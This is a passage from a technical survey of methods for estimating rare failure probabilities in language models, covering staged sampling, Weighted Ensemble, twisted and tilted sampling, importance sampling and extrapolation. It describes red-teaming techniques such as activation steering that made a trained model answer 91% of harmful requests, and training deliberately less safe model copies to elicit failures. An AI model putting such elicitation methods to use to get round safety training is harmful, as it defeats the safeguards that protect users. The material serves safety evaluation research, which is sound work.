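where π is the Student-t density, h sets the step size and ξ is a list of fresh standard normal numbers. The algorithm rejects u′ if its score is below the current threshold. Otherwise it accepts or rejects by a rule that preserves π within the level. The gradient here belongs to the fitted distribution and not to the score. It pulls samples back towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds drive them towards failure.

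### Results on small transformers

Parulekar and Liu used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of prompts. For each combination, they estimated the rates of up to 256 target tokens, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and compared the estimates with reference rates from 4.3 billion random prompts. The main competing method was one by Wu and Hilton that also extrapolates from activations.

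With over- and underestimates penalised about equally, GA-AMLS had a lower loss than the older method on the one-layer model (17.3 against 67.3) and the four-layer model (27.6 against 47.0). On the two-layer model the losses were close, at 50.8 and 53.7. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method had the lower loss on all three models, because it tends to overestimate. Two methods that search for prompts often found no failures for the rarest tokens and gave estimates of zero.

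GA-AMLS performed best on the rarest events. For tokens with rates above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷, the older method was better on the two- and four-layer models. The reference values for the very rarest tokens are noisy, since at a rate of 10⁻⁹ only about four failures are expected in 4.3 billion prompts. But when Parulekar and Liu looked only at tokens with 50 to 200 recorded failures, GA-AMLS still did better than the older method on all three models.

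Individual estimates can be far off. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimation five times for 264 tokens, including 24 chosen because the first run had badly underestimated their probabilities. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and prompt distribution. Repeated runs for the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, so an analyst who repeats the run could easily mistake consistent estimates for accurate ones, as with the meatball function.

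GA-AMLS needs few model calls because it uses the same 65,536 for every target token. But each estimate takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, enough for roughly eight million plain calls to a model this small. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, that many calls would reveal about 80 failures. The comparison should favour GA-AMLS more in a large model, since a call involves many more layers while scoring a final activation still takes only one layer.

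The probability of a harmful output is harder to estimate than that of a single token, because a harmful output spans many tokens and no single final activation determines whether the answer is dangerous. Parulekar and Liu leave such outputs and realistic prompts to future work.

### Activations that match no text

The usual objection to this approach is that a sampled activation need not correspond to any prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. (Anqi Liu is an author of both papers.) Because prompts are made of tokens, they can produce only a countable set of activations within a continuous space. Mishra et al. prove that a steered activation almost surely falls outside this set.

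They also tested this on three small models, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations it produced. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The difference can matter for safety, because one specially trained model never complied with harmful requests under a simple text attack but answered 91% of them under steering. This shows that failures can be common in activation space and hard to reach through text, though it does not show that the model was safe, since other prompts might still have worked.

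The counting argument also applies to GA-AMLS. A sample from any continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting a countable set of points, so practically none of the activations it samples belongs to a real prompt. The estimate can still be accurate if the fitted distribution gives the failure region the same probability as real prompts do. For example, a normal curve fitted to the heights of a country's adults gives a useful figure for the share above two metres, although the curve is continuous and the population is finite. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

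Parulekar and Liu tested the fitted distribution by changing the thickness of its tails. They took 12 target tokens from each of three prompt distributions on the two-layer model, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. On "hex", where the prompts are random strings of hexadecimal characters, the share depended strongly on the assumed tail:

| Fitted distribution | Hex tokens underestimated at least 1,000-fold |
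|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tail) | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal (lightest tail) | 92% |

In a single coordinate, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, while a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom does so about once in 500. If the rare token requires an activation that extreme, the estimated probability depends largely on which distribution is chosen. The recorded activations are little help in choosing, because 65,536 prompts will almost never include one that produces a token with a rate of 10⁻⁸.

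Hex also accounts for the near tie between the two methods on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 on hex, compared with 66 for the older method, but it averaged 19 over the other seven distributions, compared with 52. The thickness made little difference on the other two distributions in the tail test. An evaluator with a new prompt distribution would not know beforehand whether the thickness would matter.

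Poor exploration by the local moves could also produce underestimates, but Parulekar and Liu found little sign of it. The algorithm accepted moves at close to the intended rate of 57%, and the scores lost their correlation within about 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 per level. It was sampling efficiently from the wrong distribution, so the error formula for subset simulation would not have revealed the problem.

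Parulekar and Liu chose five degrees of freedom by tuning on tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are high enough to check by plain sampling. This procedure is sensible, and an evaluator could repeat it elsewhere. But it assumes that a curve that fits at one in 10,000 also fits at one in a billion, and the hex results show how serious a mistake can be.

A better-fitting distribution might help. The default treats the 512 coordinates as independent, although whitening only makes them uncorrelated. When Parulekar and Liu used a version in which extreme values tend to occur together, the share of severe underestimates on hex fell from 8% to zero, but with 12 tokens this is a difference of one token. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a more flexible option, a diffusion model trained to learn the distribution, but such a model would also have to learn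 the far tail from a sample that hardly contains it.

Evaluators may also become able to search for text whose activations are close to a sampled one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a chosen direction in another model. Running the text through that other model shows whether it activates the direction. An evaluator could use such a tool to check whether a prompt can produce a failure found in activation space, though finding one such prompt would not show how probable such prompts are.

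## The view that staged sampling should run on tokens, without a continuous space

A language model writes one token at a time, so its outputs already come in stages. An evaluator can stop the model partway through an answer, copy the unfinished text, and let the model continue each copy with fresh randomness. These copies start to differ as soon as the model continues them, whereas subset simulation copies complete outputs, which stay identical until local moves change them. Each continued copy also ends as text that the model could have written. Researchers who take this view therefore see no need for a continuous space.

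### Splitting along the length of an output

Subset simulation splits complete samples by severity, as Parulekar and Liu do with activations. The alternative is to split by length. The stages are then checkpoints, for example every ten tokens, and the quantity that matters at each one is

ψ(x) = Pr[failure | the output begins with x],

where x is the text so far. Before the first token, ψ equals the failure rate p. After the last token, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. In between, some partial outputs are much more likely to end in failure than others, and the sampler should spend more of its effort on those.

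Suppose one story in 1,000 contains an insult by its 20th token, 1% of those stories turn out toxic, and no others do. The rate of toxic stories is then 10⁻⁵, so plain sampling with 10,000 stories will usually find none. A splitting algorithm stops all 10,000 at the 20th token and finds about ten with an insult. It gives these ten half of the 10,000 places, or about 500 copies each, and divides each story's weight among its copies, so each copy has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁴. About 50 of the 5,000 copies turn out toxic, which gives an estimate of 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁵, matching the true rate. The relative error is about 35%, compared with 316% for plain sampling. Most of the remaining error comes from the random number of insults among the first 10,000 stories, which further copying can't reduce.

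Staged sampling saves computation only if outputs show early signs of failure. If the dangerous outputs look like the others until the last few tokens, the algorithm can't tell which partial outputs to copy. Earlier checkpoints also can't help if a single token accounts for all the improbability, such as a first word that turns a refusal into an answer once in 100,000 draws. Splitting is also useless under greedy decoding, because every copy continues the same way.

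Defining stages by severity has one advantage over defining them by length, which is that the algorithm can set the thresholds as it runs. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that in large runs, these thresholds are as good as the best fixed ones. A checkpoint at token 30 has no such guarantee, because the model may be no closer to failure than it was at token 20.

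### How Weighted Ensemble works

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced the Weighted Ensemble method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to one another. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. For a fixed prompt, it works like this:

1. Start N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each output to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial outputs into groups that should have similar chances of failure, and add up the weights in each group. Call the total W.
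4. Give every occupied group about the same number of places, n. Fill each place with a random member of the group, chosen in proportion to its weight, and give the new copy a weight of W/n.
5. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

The algorithm makes copies within a rare group with few members and removes members from a crowded group, giving their weight to those that remain. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the algorithm never discards a whole group for having a low score, unlike subset simulation, which discards samples below a threshold.

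The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. To see why, multiply each partial output's weight by its ψ and add up the results. This sum is p at the start. When the model extends an output, ψ may rise or fall, but its average over the possible continuations equals its old value. Copying also leaves the sum unchanged on average. A group has n places, each with weight W/n, and member i fills a place with probability wᵢ/W, so the group's expected contribution is

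n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W)ψᵢ = Σ wᵢψᵢ,

which is what it was before. The number of places and the group's total weight both cancel. At the end, every ψ is 0 or 1, and the sum is the estimate. The evaluator may even change the grouping rule during the run, as long as the rule uses only what has already happened.

A poor grouping does increase the variance. Each group adds (W²/n) × V at each copying step, where V is the variance of ψ among its members. It doesn't matter which members the algorithm copies if they all have the same chance of failure, but when one member of a large group accounts for nearly all of its risk, the algorithm may drop that member by chance.

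Meaningless groups can be worse than no groups. Suppose the evaluator splits a population at random into groups with 10% and 90% of the weight and gives each group half the places. The larger group then gets too few places, and the checkpoint's contribution to the variance of a large run rises by 64% under Liu and colleagues' formula. By the same analysis, doubling the number of groups helps only if it more than halves the weighted variation within groups. The ideal number of places for each group depends on ψ, which is unknown, so Liu and colleagues divided the places equally.

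### Tests on toxic stories and harmful requests

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and a prompt in which a girl finds an old cabinet. A classifier scored the stories for toxicity. Plain sampling with 1,048,576 stories gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That rate corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so it has a relative error of about 28%. Each run of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 stories, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 runs.

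A partial story's toxicity score tells us little before anything toxic has appeared, so Liu and colleagues also tried using activations to group partial stories up to the eighth checkpoint and toxicity scores after that. In the table, the gain is the number of plain samples needed to match the precision of one Weighted Ensemble sample.

| Grouping | Average estimate | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
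|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations averaged over the text, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |
| Latest token's activations in layer 3 and the final layer, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 2.02 |
| Latest token's activations in layer 3, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |

The best grouping roughly halves the number of samples needed, a far smaller saving than subset simulation achieves on engineering problems. A single run still has a relative error of about 160%, compared with 240% for plain sampling. The clearer benefit is that few runs return zero, whereas about 84% of plain sampling runs with 14,336 samples would. The choice of activations also matters a great deal. One of the three options brought no gain, and an evaluator with a new prompt would not know beforehand which to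 use.

Grouping by toxicity score alone needed more samples than plain sampling even though 97% of the final stories were toxic, so producing many failures doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Most of these stories probably descended from a few early fragments, and each run's estimate would then have depended on which fragments it happened to start with.

The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. For three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 plain samples each gave reference rates of 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for hate and harassment, and 0.25% for illegal goods. Weighted Ensemble with activations and 1,024 samples gave average estimates of 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31% over five runs. These were closer to the references than those from two competing methods, but Liu and colleagues do not report a gain over plain sampling here. Applying their formula to the spread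 of the five runs gives gains of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5. Five runs are too few to measure a spread well, but there is no sign of an improvement for the first two requests, where the rates are high enough that 1,024 plain samples contain dozens of failures.

Weighted Ensemble's samples can also be reused if the definition of harm changes after the run. All the text comes from the original model, so the evaluator can judge the same outputs again and add up the weights of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues tested this with another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold in steps, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from reused samples stayed within about 3% of the reference when the grouping used activations. The two competing methods had steered their sampling towards the original definition, and their estimates were about 60% too low at the lowest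 threshold.

### Learning where a partial output is heading

One of those competing methods is twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, brought it to language models two years before Weighted Ensemble. It also copies partial outputs, but instead of sorting them into groups, it learns a function t(x), called a twist, that approximates ψ(x). When the model extends a partial output from x to x′, the new text gets the weight

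t(x′)/t(x),

and the algorithm copies outputs in proportion to their weights. At the last step, the judge's verdict C replaces t(x′). If t is 1 before the first token, the estimate is the product of the average weights at each step, much as subset simulation multiplies the shares that pass each threshold.

Errors in the twist cancel on average. Along any one output, the weights multiply to

[t(x₁)/1] × [t(x₂)/t(x₁)] × … × [C/t(x_last)] = C,

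so an output that gains copies because of a high twist loses the same factor later. *Foresight* (2026), which studies rare events in random processes generally, notes that any positive twist keeps such an estimate unbiased. By contrast, using a classifier's predicted probability directly as the estimate would carry over any error in the classifier's calibration. A bad twist still makes the estimate noisy. If it is far too low for some dangerous partial outputs, most runs will drop them.

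The twist can also make high-twist tokens more likely to be sampled next, with the weights correcting for this. Weighted Ensemble does not change the model's token probabilities.

Twisted sampling has not yet outperformed plain sampling in these tests. In the cabinet test, with the same budget, it gave an average estimate of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ and returned zero in 12.5% of runs. Liu and colleagues give no gain for it, but the spread they report implies a gain of about 0.47. For the illegal-goods request, all five of its runs returned zero. The developers of Weighted Ensemble, a rival method, ran these tests, but Yang and colleagues also found little benefit. Their variant averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain sampling on ten events, each the appearance of a particular token with a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

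One likely reason is that the twist has to learn what leads to failure from examples of failures, which ordinary samples rarely contain. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) address this in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* by training the base model on its own guided outputs, which makes the target less rare before the next round of learning.

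In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, who wrote Weighted Ensemble with one other person, proposed another remedy in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. They add intermediate levels between ordinary outputs and failures. If 10% of outputs pass a threshold, 10,000 samples contain about 1,000 that pass it, which is enough to start learning a twist. That twist can then help produce examples for a higher threshold. The method thus splits by length within each output and by severity between levels.

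This again requires a graded score, which a judge with only two verdicts cannot supply. The later tests of Weighted Ensemble compare it with the original twisted sampler, not the multilevel one, so they do not show which of the group's own methods works better.

### Local moves on whole completions

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also work directly on tokens, but they keep complete outputs and local moves. Their method comes from statistical physics. Instead of cutting off samples below a threshold, it tilts the model's distribution towards high scores. A completion y with score s(y) has the tilted probability

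p_b(y) = e^(b·s(y)) p(y) / Z(b),

where p(y) is its ordinary probability, b sets the strength of the tilt and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A local move cuts the completion at a random position and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. For completions of equal length, the algorithm accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^(b(s′ − s))),

where s and s′ are the old and new scores. The model's own token probabilities cancel out of this rule, because the model itself wrote the new ending. With b = 0.5, for instance, the algorithm accepts a rewrite that lowers the score by 2 about 37% of the time.

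Dorman and colleagues run the chain at a series of increasing tilt strengths, then combine all the samples and reweight them to the original distribution. The reweighting requires the unknown values of Z(b), which the method estimates from the same samples. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping samples, much as each level of subset simulation must contain enough samples from the next. The estimate is unbiased only in the limit of long runs, whereas Weighted Ensemble's is unbiased for any number of samples.

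The test used TinyStories-8M and a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. One of the scores was the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. A high score counts as unwanted behaviour for a model that writes children's stories. Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts in each direction, with a total of about 8 million completions, and compared the results with 4.2 million plain samples. Each local move rewrites only half the completion on average, so each method generated about 400 million tokens.

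The tilted samples gave estimates for readability scores that were orders of magnitude too rare to appear among the plain samples, and those estimates have no independent check. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by almost as much as their own size. They conclude that these figures are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Chains with a strong tilt often got stuck. Some reached text such as "Trurururu", which scores as extremely hard to read because the word never ends. Almost any rewrite would lower the score, so the algorithm kept rejecting the proposed changes. Early tokens are also hard to change. In a 100-token completion, only about 5% of the moves can alter the fifth token, and those moves discard nearly all the text that produced the high score. Weighted Ensemble avoids this problem by making its choices about early text soon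 after it is generated, although it cannot revise that text later.

Tilting also needs a graded score. For safety tests with a yes-or-no verdict, Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a smoother proxy, such as the number of words associated with unsafe text, and using the verdict only in the final estimate. This helps only if the proxy increases as outputs get closer to the failures that matter.

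Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the readability experiment with 6.68 million completions and then tried to reduce the error without generating more text. They trained simple predictors to estimate, from each partial story, the probability that its final score would fall in a narrow range. A perfect predictor, equivalent to knowing ψ, would have removed all the variance. The predictors chosen by cross-validation removed a median of 12% of the variance, about as much as generating 900,000 more completions would have.

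Averaging over only the final token's probabilities already removed 8%, so predictions from earlier text added little. Predicting whether a story will fall in a narrow readability range is harder than predicting whether it will be toxic, and better predictors may exist. But the result suggests ψ can be hard to learn even from millions of samples.

### What the evaluator needs, and the choice of prompt

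All of these methods require continuing a partial output. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but some commercial interfaces do not let users supply the beginning of the model's answer, and an outside evaluator cannot copy hidden reasoning partway through. Stopping at ten checkpoints also means that each output takes ten calls instead of one, although the number of generated tokens is the same as for plain sampling.

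The more effective versions of Weighted Ensemble also need activations. Without them, an evaluator can group partial outputs by the harm score or by embeddings from a separate model. Liu and colleagues suggested embeddings but did not test them. In the cabinet test, grouping by the harm score alone worsened the results.

Both Liu and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues fix the prompt, which is a more basic limit. To cover many requests, Dorman and colleagues propose combining estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation that Jones and colleagues use.

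It should also be possible to include the prompt in the splitting, although neither group tries this. A second language model could write the prompts, and its distribution would serve as the reference prompt distribution. The prompt and the answer would form one long text, which the second model starts and the model under test finishes. The proof that Weighted Ensemble is unbiased requires only that each new piece of text comes from the right distribution given the text before it, so it should still hold when different models write the prompt and the answer. In related work, Zhao and colleagues treat automated red-teaming as sampling from a target distribution over whole sequences.

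Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and the model under test answers one in 1,000 of those harmfully, so the overall rate is 10⁻⁶. At a checkpoint at the end of the prompt, the sampler could use a simple classifier to recognise dangerous subjects and give them half of its 10,000 samples. This would produce about five failures, compared with 0.01 without the checkpoint. It could work even with greedy decoding, since the prompts would still vary.

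The gain would be smaller if failures came from prompts that look harmless, because the grouping would have to separate those prompts from the rest before the model under test had written anything. The estimate would also depend on the model that writes the prompts, as RareTrap's estimates depend on its embedding model. But the prompts would be ordinary text, and the evaluator could instruct or train the prompt-writing model to imitate a particular group of users.

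## The view that staging is the wrong tool and the sampler should be changed

Splitting works only if some samples look more dangerous than others before any of them fails. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures have no natural score. Whether an AI agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no question, and nothing obvious measures how close a harmless run came to doing it. (They also argue that computing the ideal score would be as hard as computing the failure rate itself.)

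Researchers who take this view change the sampler instead of using levels. Some draw outputs from an altered model that fails often and reweight the results. Others measure the failure rate under conditions where it is high, then extrapolate to conditions where it is low.

### Importance sampling, one token at a time

For a fixed prompt, let M(y) be the probability that the model under test writes the output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model, called the proposal model, writes it. With C(y) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

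p = Σ M(y) C(y) = Σ q(y) × [M(y)/q(y)] × C(y).

The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from q. An evaluator can therefore draw N outputs from the proposal model and estimate p by

(1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) C(yᵢ), with w(y) = M(y)/q(y).

The best possible proposal would generate only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its probabilities depend on p.

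A language model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the weight is also a product, with one ratio per token. Suppose a model can fail only by writing one of two three-token outputs, A and B:

| Output | Original model | Proposal model | Ratio for each token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.02, 0.625, 0.625 | 0.0078 |
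| B | 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.02, 20, 5 | 2 |

The true failure rate is 0.45%. In a run of 100 samples, the proposal model writes A about 32 times. About nine runs in ten contain no B, and their estimates are close to 0.25%. A run with one B gives about 2.25%, five times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, even though the estimate from almost every individual run is wrong.

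Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and v the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative error is then

[ (1 − r)/r + v/r ] / N.

The first term is large when failures are scarce under the proposal, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. In the example, the first is 2.1 and the second is 195. Failures are 71 times as common under the proposal as under the original model, but the variance is only about 11% lower than with plain sampling.

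Longer outputs make this worse because small differences multiply. If the proposal makes each token of some failure 5% less probable than the original model does, the weight of that failure is about 170 after 100 tokens and 28,500 after 200. The proposal therefore has to make failures common while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

### Searching for prompts that produce a rare token

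This line of work on language models began with the benchmark by Wu and Hilton, in which a failure means that one particular token, the target, comes next. Each method could make 65,536 calls to the model, too few for plain sampling to be of use at rates of 10⁻⁵ and below. Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the target token's logit, and then draws the helpful tokens more often. It can't represent combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.
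- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** scores the whole prompt. It samples from q(x) ∝ D(x)e^(s(x)/T), where D is the original distribution of prompts, s(x) is the target's logit and T controls the strength of the tilt. It gets these samples through one-token local moves, with gradients guiding the choice of replacement.

The other two methods estimate the probability from random prompts, without searching for one that produces the target token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the final activation for each of 65,536 random prompts and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that give the target token the highest logit. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the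 target's logit and the highest logit.

Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate p̂ of a true rate p as p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the baseline. The baseline was barely better than always guessing the same number. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that makes local moves worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

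Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting their estimates with data that an evaluator would not have. Many raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so they rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true rates they knew. The events are also artificial, because a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

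Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers. They made the proposal model by adjusting the target model's internal activations so that it refused harmful requests less often. A stronger adjustment produces more failures but also makes the outputs less like the target model's, so the importance weights become more uneven.

Blending some of the original model's token probabilities into the proposal limits this effect, and so does switching to the original model after the first few tokens. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so the rest of the answer adds nothing to the spread of the weights. Switching early works well for refusals because the opening words often determine whether the model will comply. Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the adjustment, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used one proposal per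 model for all the requests.

On the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling test, Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with reference estimates from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and they estimated rates around 10⁻⁴ from only 500. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, which they measured on harmless but leading questions. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

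However, the references are weak for low failure rates. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, a reference is based on about one failure, and the comparison excludes requests whose reference was zero. The evidence is better at 10⁻³, where a reference is based on about ten failures.

Some of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to Phi-4, and plain sampling cannot check them. Phi-4 may be very safe on that request, or the proposal model may have produced only failures that Phi-4 almost never would and missed the more likely ones.

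### Training the sampler

To build their proposal models, Angell and colleagues needed examples of the unwanted behaviour, and failures to tune on. Both may be unavailable when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to fail more often without needing to see a failure first. Each round of training has three parts:

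1. The current copy writes a batch of outputs.
2. The algorithm changes the copy's weights to raise a search signal, a number that should go up as failure becomes more likely. A penalty discourages token probabilities that depart from the original model's.
3. The algorithm strengthens the penalty if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and relaxes it if they are more even than necessary.

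After 300 rounds, the evaluator freezes the copy and draws fresh samples for the estimate.

The search signal can be broader than the definition of the failure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward any attempt to delete data. The proposal would then produce some attempts without the permissions, which the exact yes-or-no test would discard. A signal that misses some of the failures does more harm, because training may make those failures even rarer in the proposal's samples and give them enormous weights. The penalty cannot bring back failures that the signal consistently misses.

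The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Of these, 246 were the appearance of one particular token somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The others involved a profanity classifier or combinations of three tokens.

Single tokens are unusually good test cases because their rates can be measured without waiting for them to appear. At every step, the model assigns a probability to the target token. The sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance has an expected value exactly equal to the rate, so averaging the sum over many outputs estimates it. With about a million outputs, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%, far more precisely than counting would allow.

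They measured accuracy by the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. For GPT-2 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this error averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 15, with 128 samples per estimate. The table shows what it takes to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten on GPT-2. Its last column compares total computing time, including training.

| Event | Plain samples | Samples after training | Gain in computing time |
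|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 10, rate 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token in 50, rate 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order, rate 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, rate 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens in order, rate 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain stayed above 800 at every length and accuracy level shown, including the strictest accuracy level, a factor of about three. Local moves guided by the same signal found no failures for tokens rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Gemma-2 was harder and needed 1,445 samples after training, compared with 349 for GPT-2.

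The loss in the last row comes from training time. For ten-token outputs on GPT-2, training takes as long as drawing about 46,000 plain samples. Plain sampling reaches the factor-of-ten standard with about 3/p samples, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Training a proposal for a single token therefore saves time only at failure rates below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The evaluator also has to train a new proposal for each kind of failure, but can judge the samples from Weighted Ensemble again under a new definition of failure.

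These are the largest verified gains of any method for language-model outputs discussed so far, but the search signal was close to ideal because the algorithm made a token appear by raising that token's own log-probability. There is no equally direct signal for dangerous medical advice or a destructive sequence of tool calls. Yang and colleagues ran a small test with a mismatched signal, in which the proposal had learned to produce one token but the event also required others or allowed alternatives. Errors grew with the mismatch. The method does not need a score that defines levels, but it still needs a graded signal to learn from.

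### Extending a trend

Extrapolation can do without samples of the rare failure altogether. Jones and colleagues, who forecast the worst prompts in a large set from a smaller one, take their curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The theory suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d ln n,

where c and d are constants. Put differently, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

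Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third, when prompts become ten times rarer. Two more tenfold steps at the same rate take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, which forecasts a failure probability of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. The forecast is sensitive to the starting points. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as high, the forecast would fall to 0.3%.

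Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, their forecast of the highest failure probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, which shows the risk of predicting the worst prompts from the typical ones.

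Most of these probabilities were for one fixed sentence or keyword, and can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single call. A real failure can be worded in many ways, so a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku drew 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, but repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed, and Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst cases among the rest.

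The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the number of test prompts, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running that many.

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, follows a trend between two models instead of across prompts. It takes the original model and a version that rarely refuses, and chooses each token using the mixture

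α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits).

The mixture ranges from the less safe model at α = 0 to the original model at α = 1. In experiments on the small open model Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, once the rate was below 50%. An evaluator can therefore measure the rate where failures are still common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, extending the line gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for the original model.

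The method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, but this figure comes from a sorting task. The task was to take harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. A method can sort requests well and still get their rates wrong by a constant factor. The tested method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison used the less safe model without the blending and handover that Angell and colleagues found useful.

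The line might not stay straight. In the example, if its slope halved beyond α = 0.7, the true rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly thirty times the forecast.

### Access, and failures the altered model never shows

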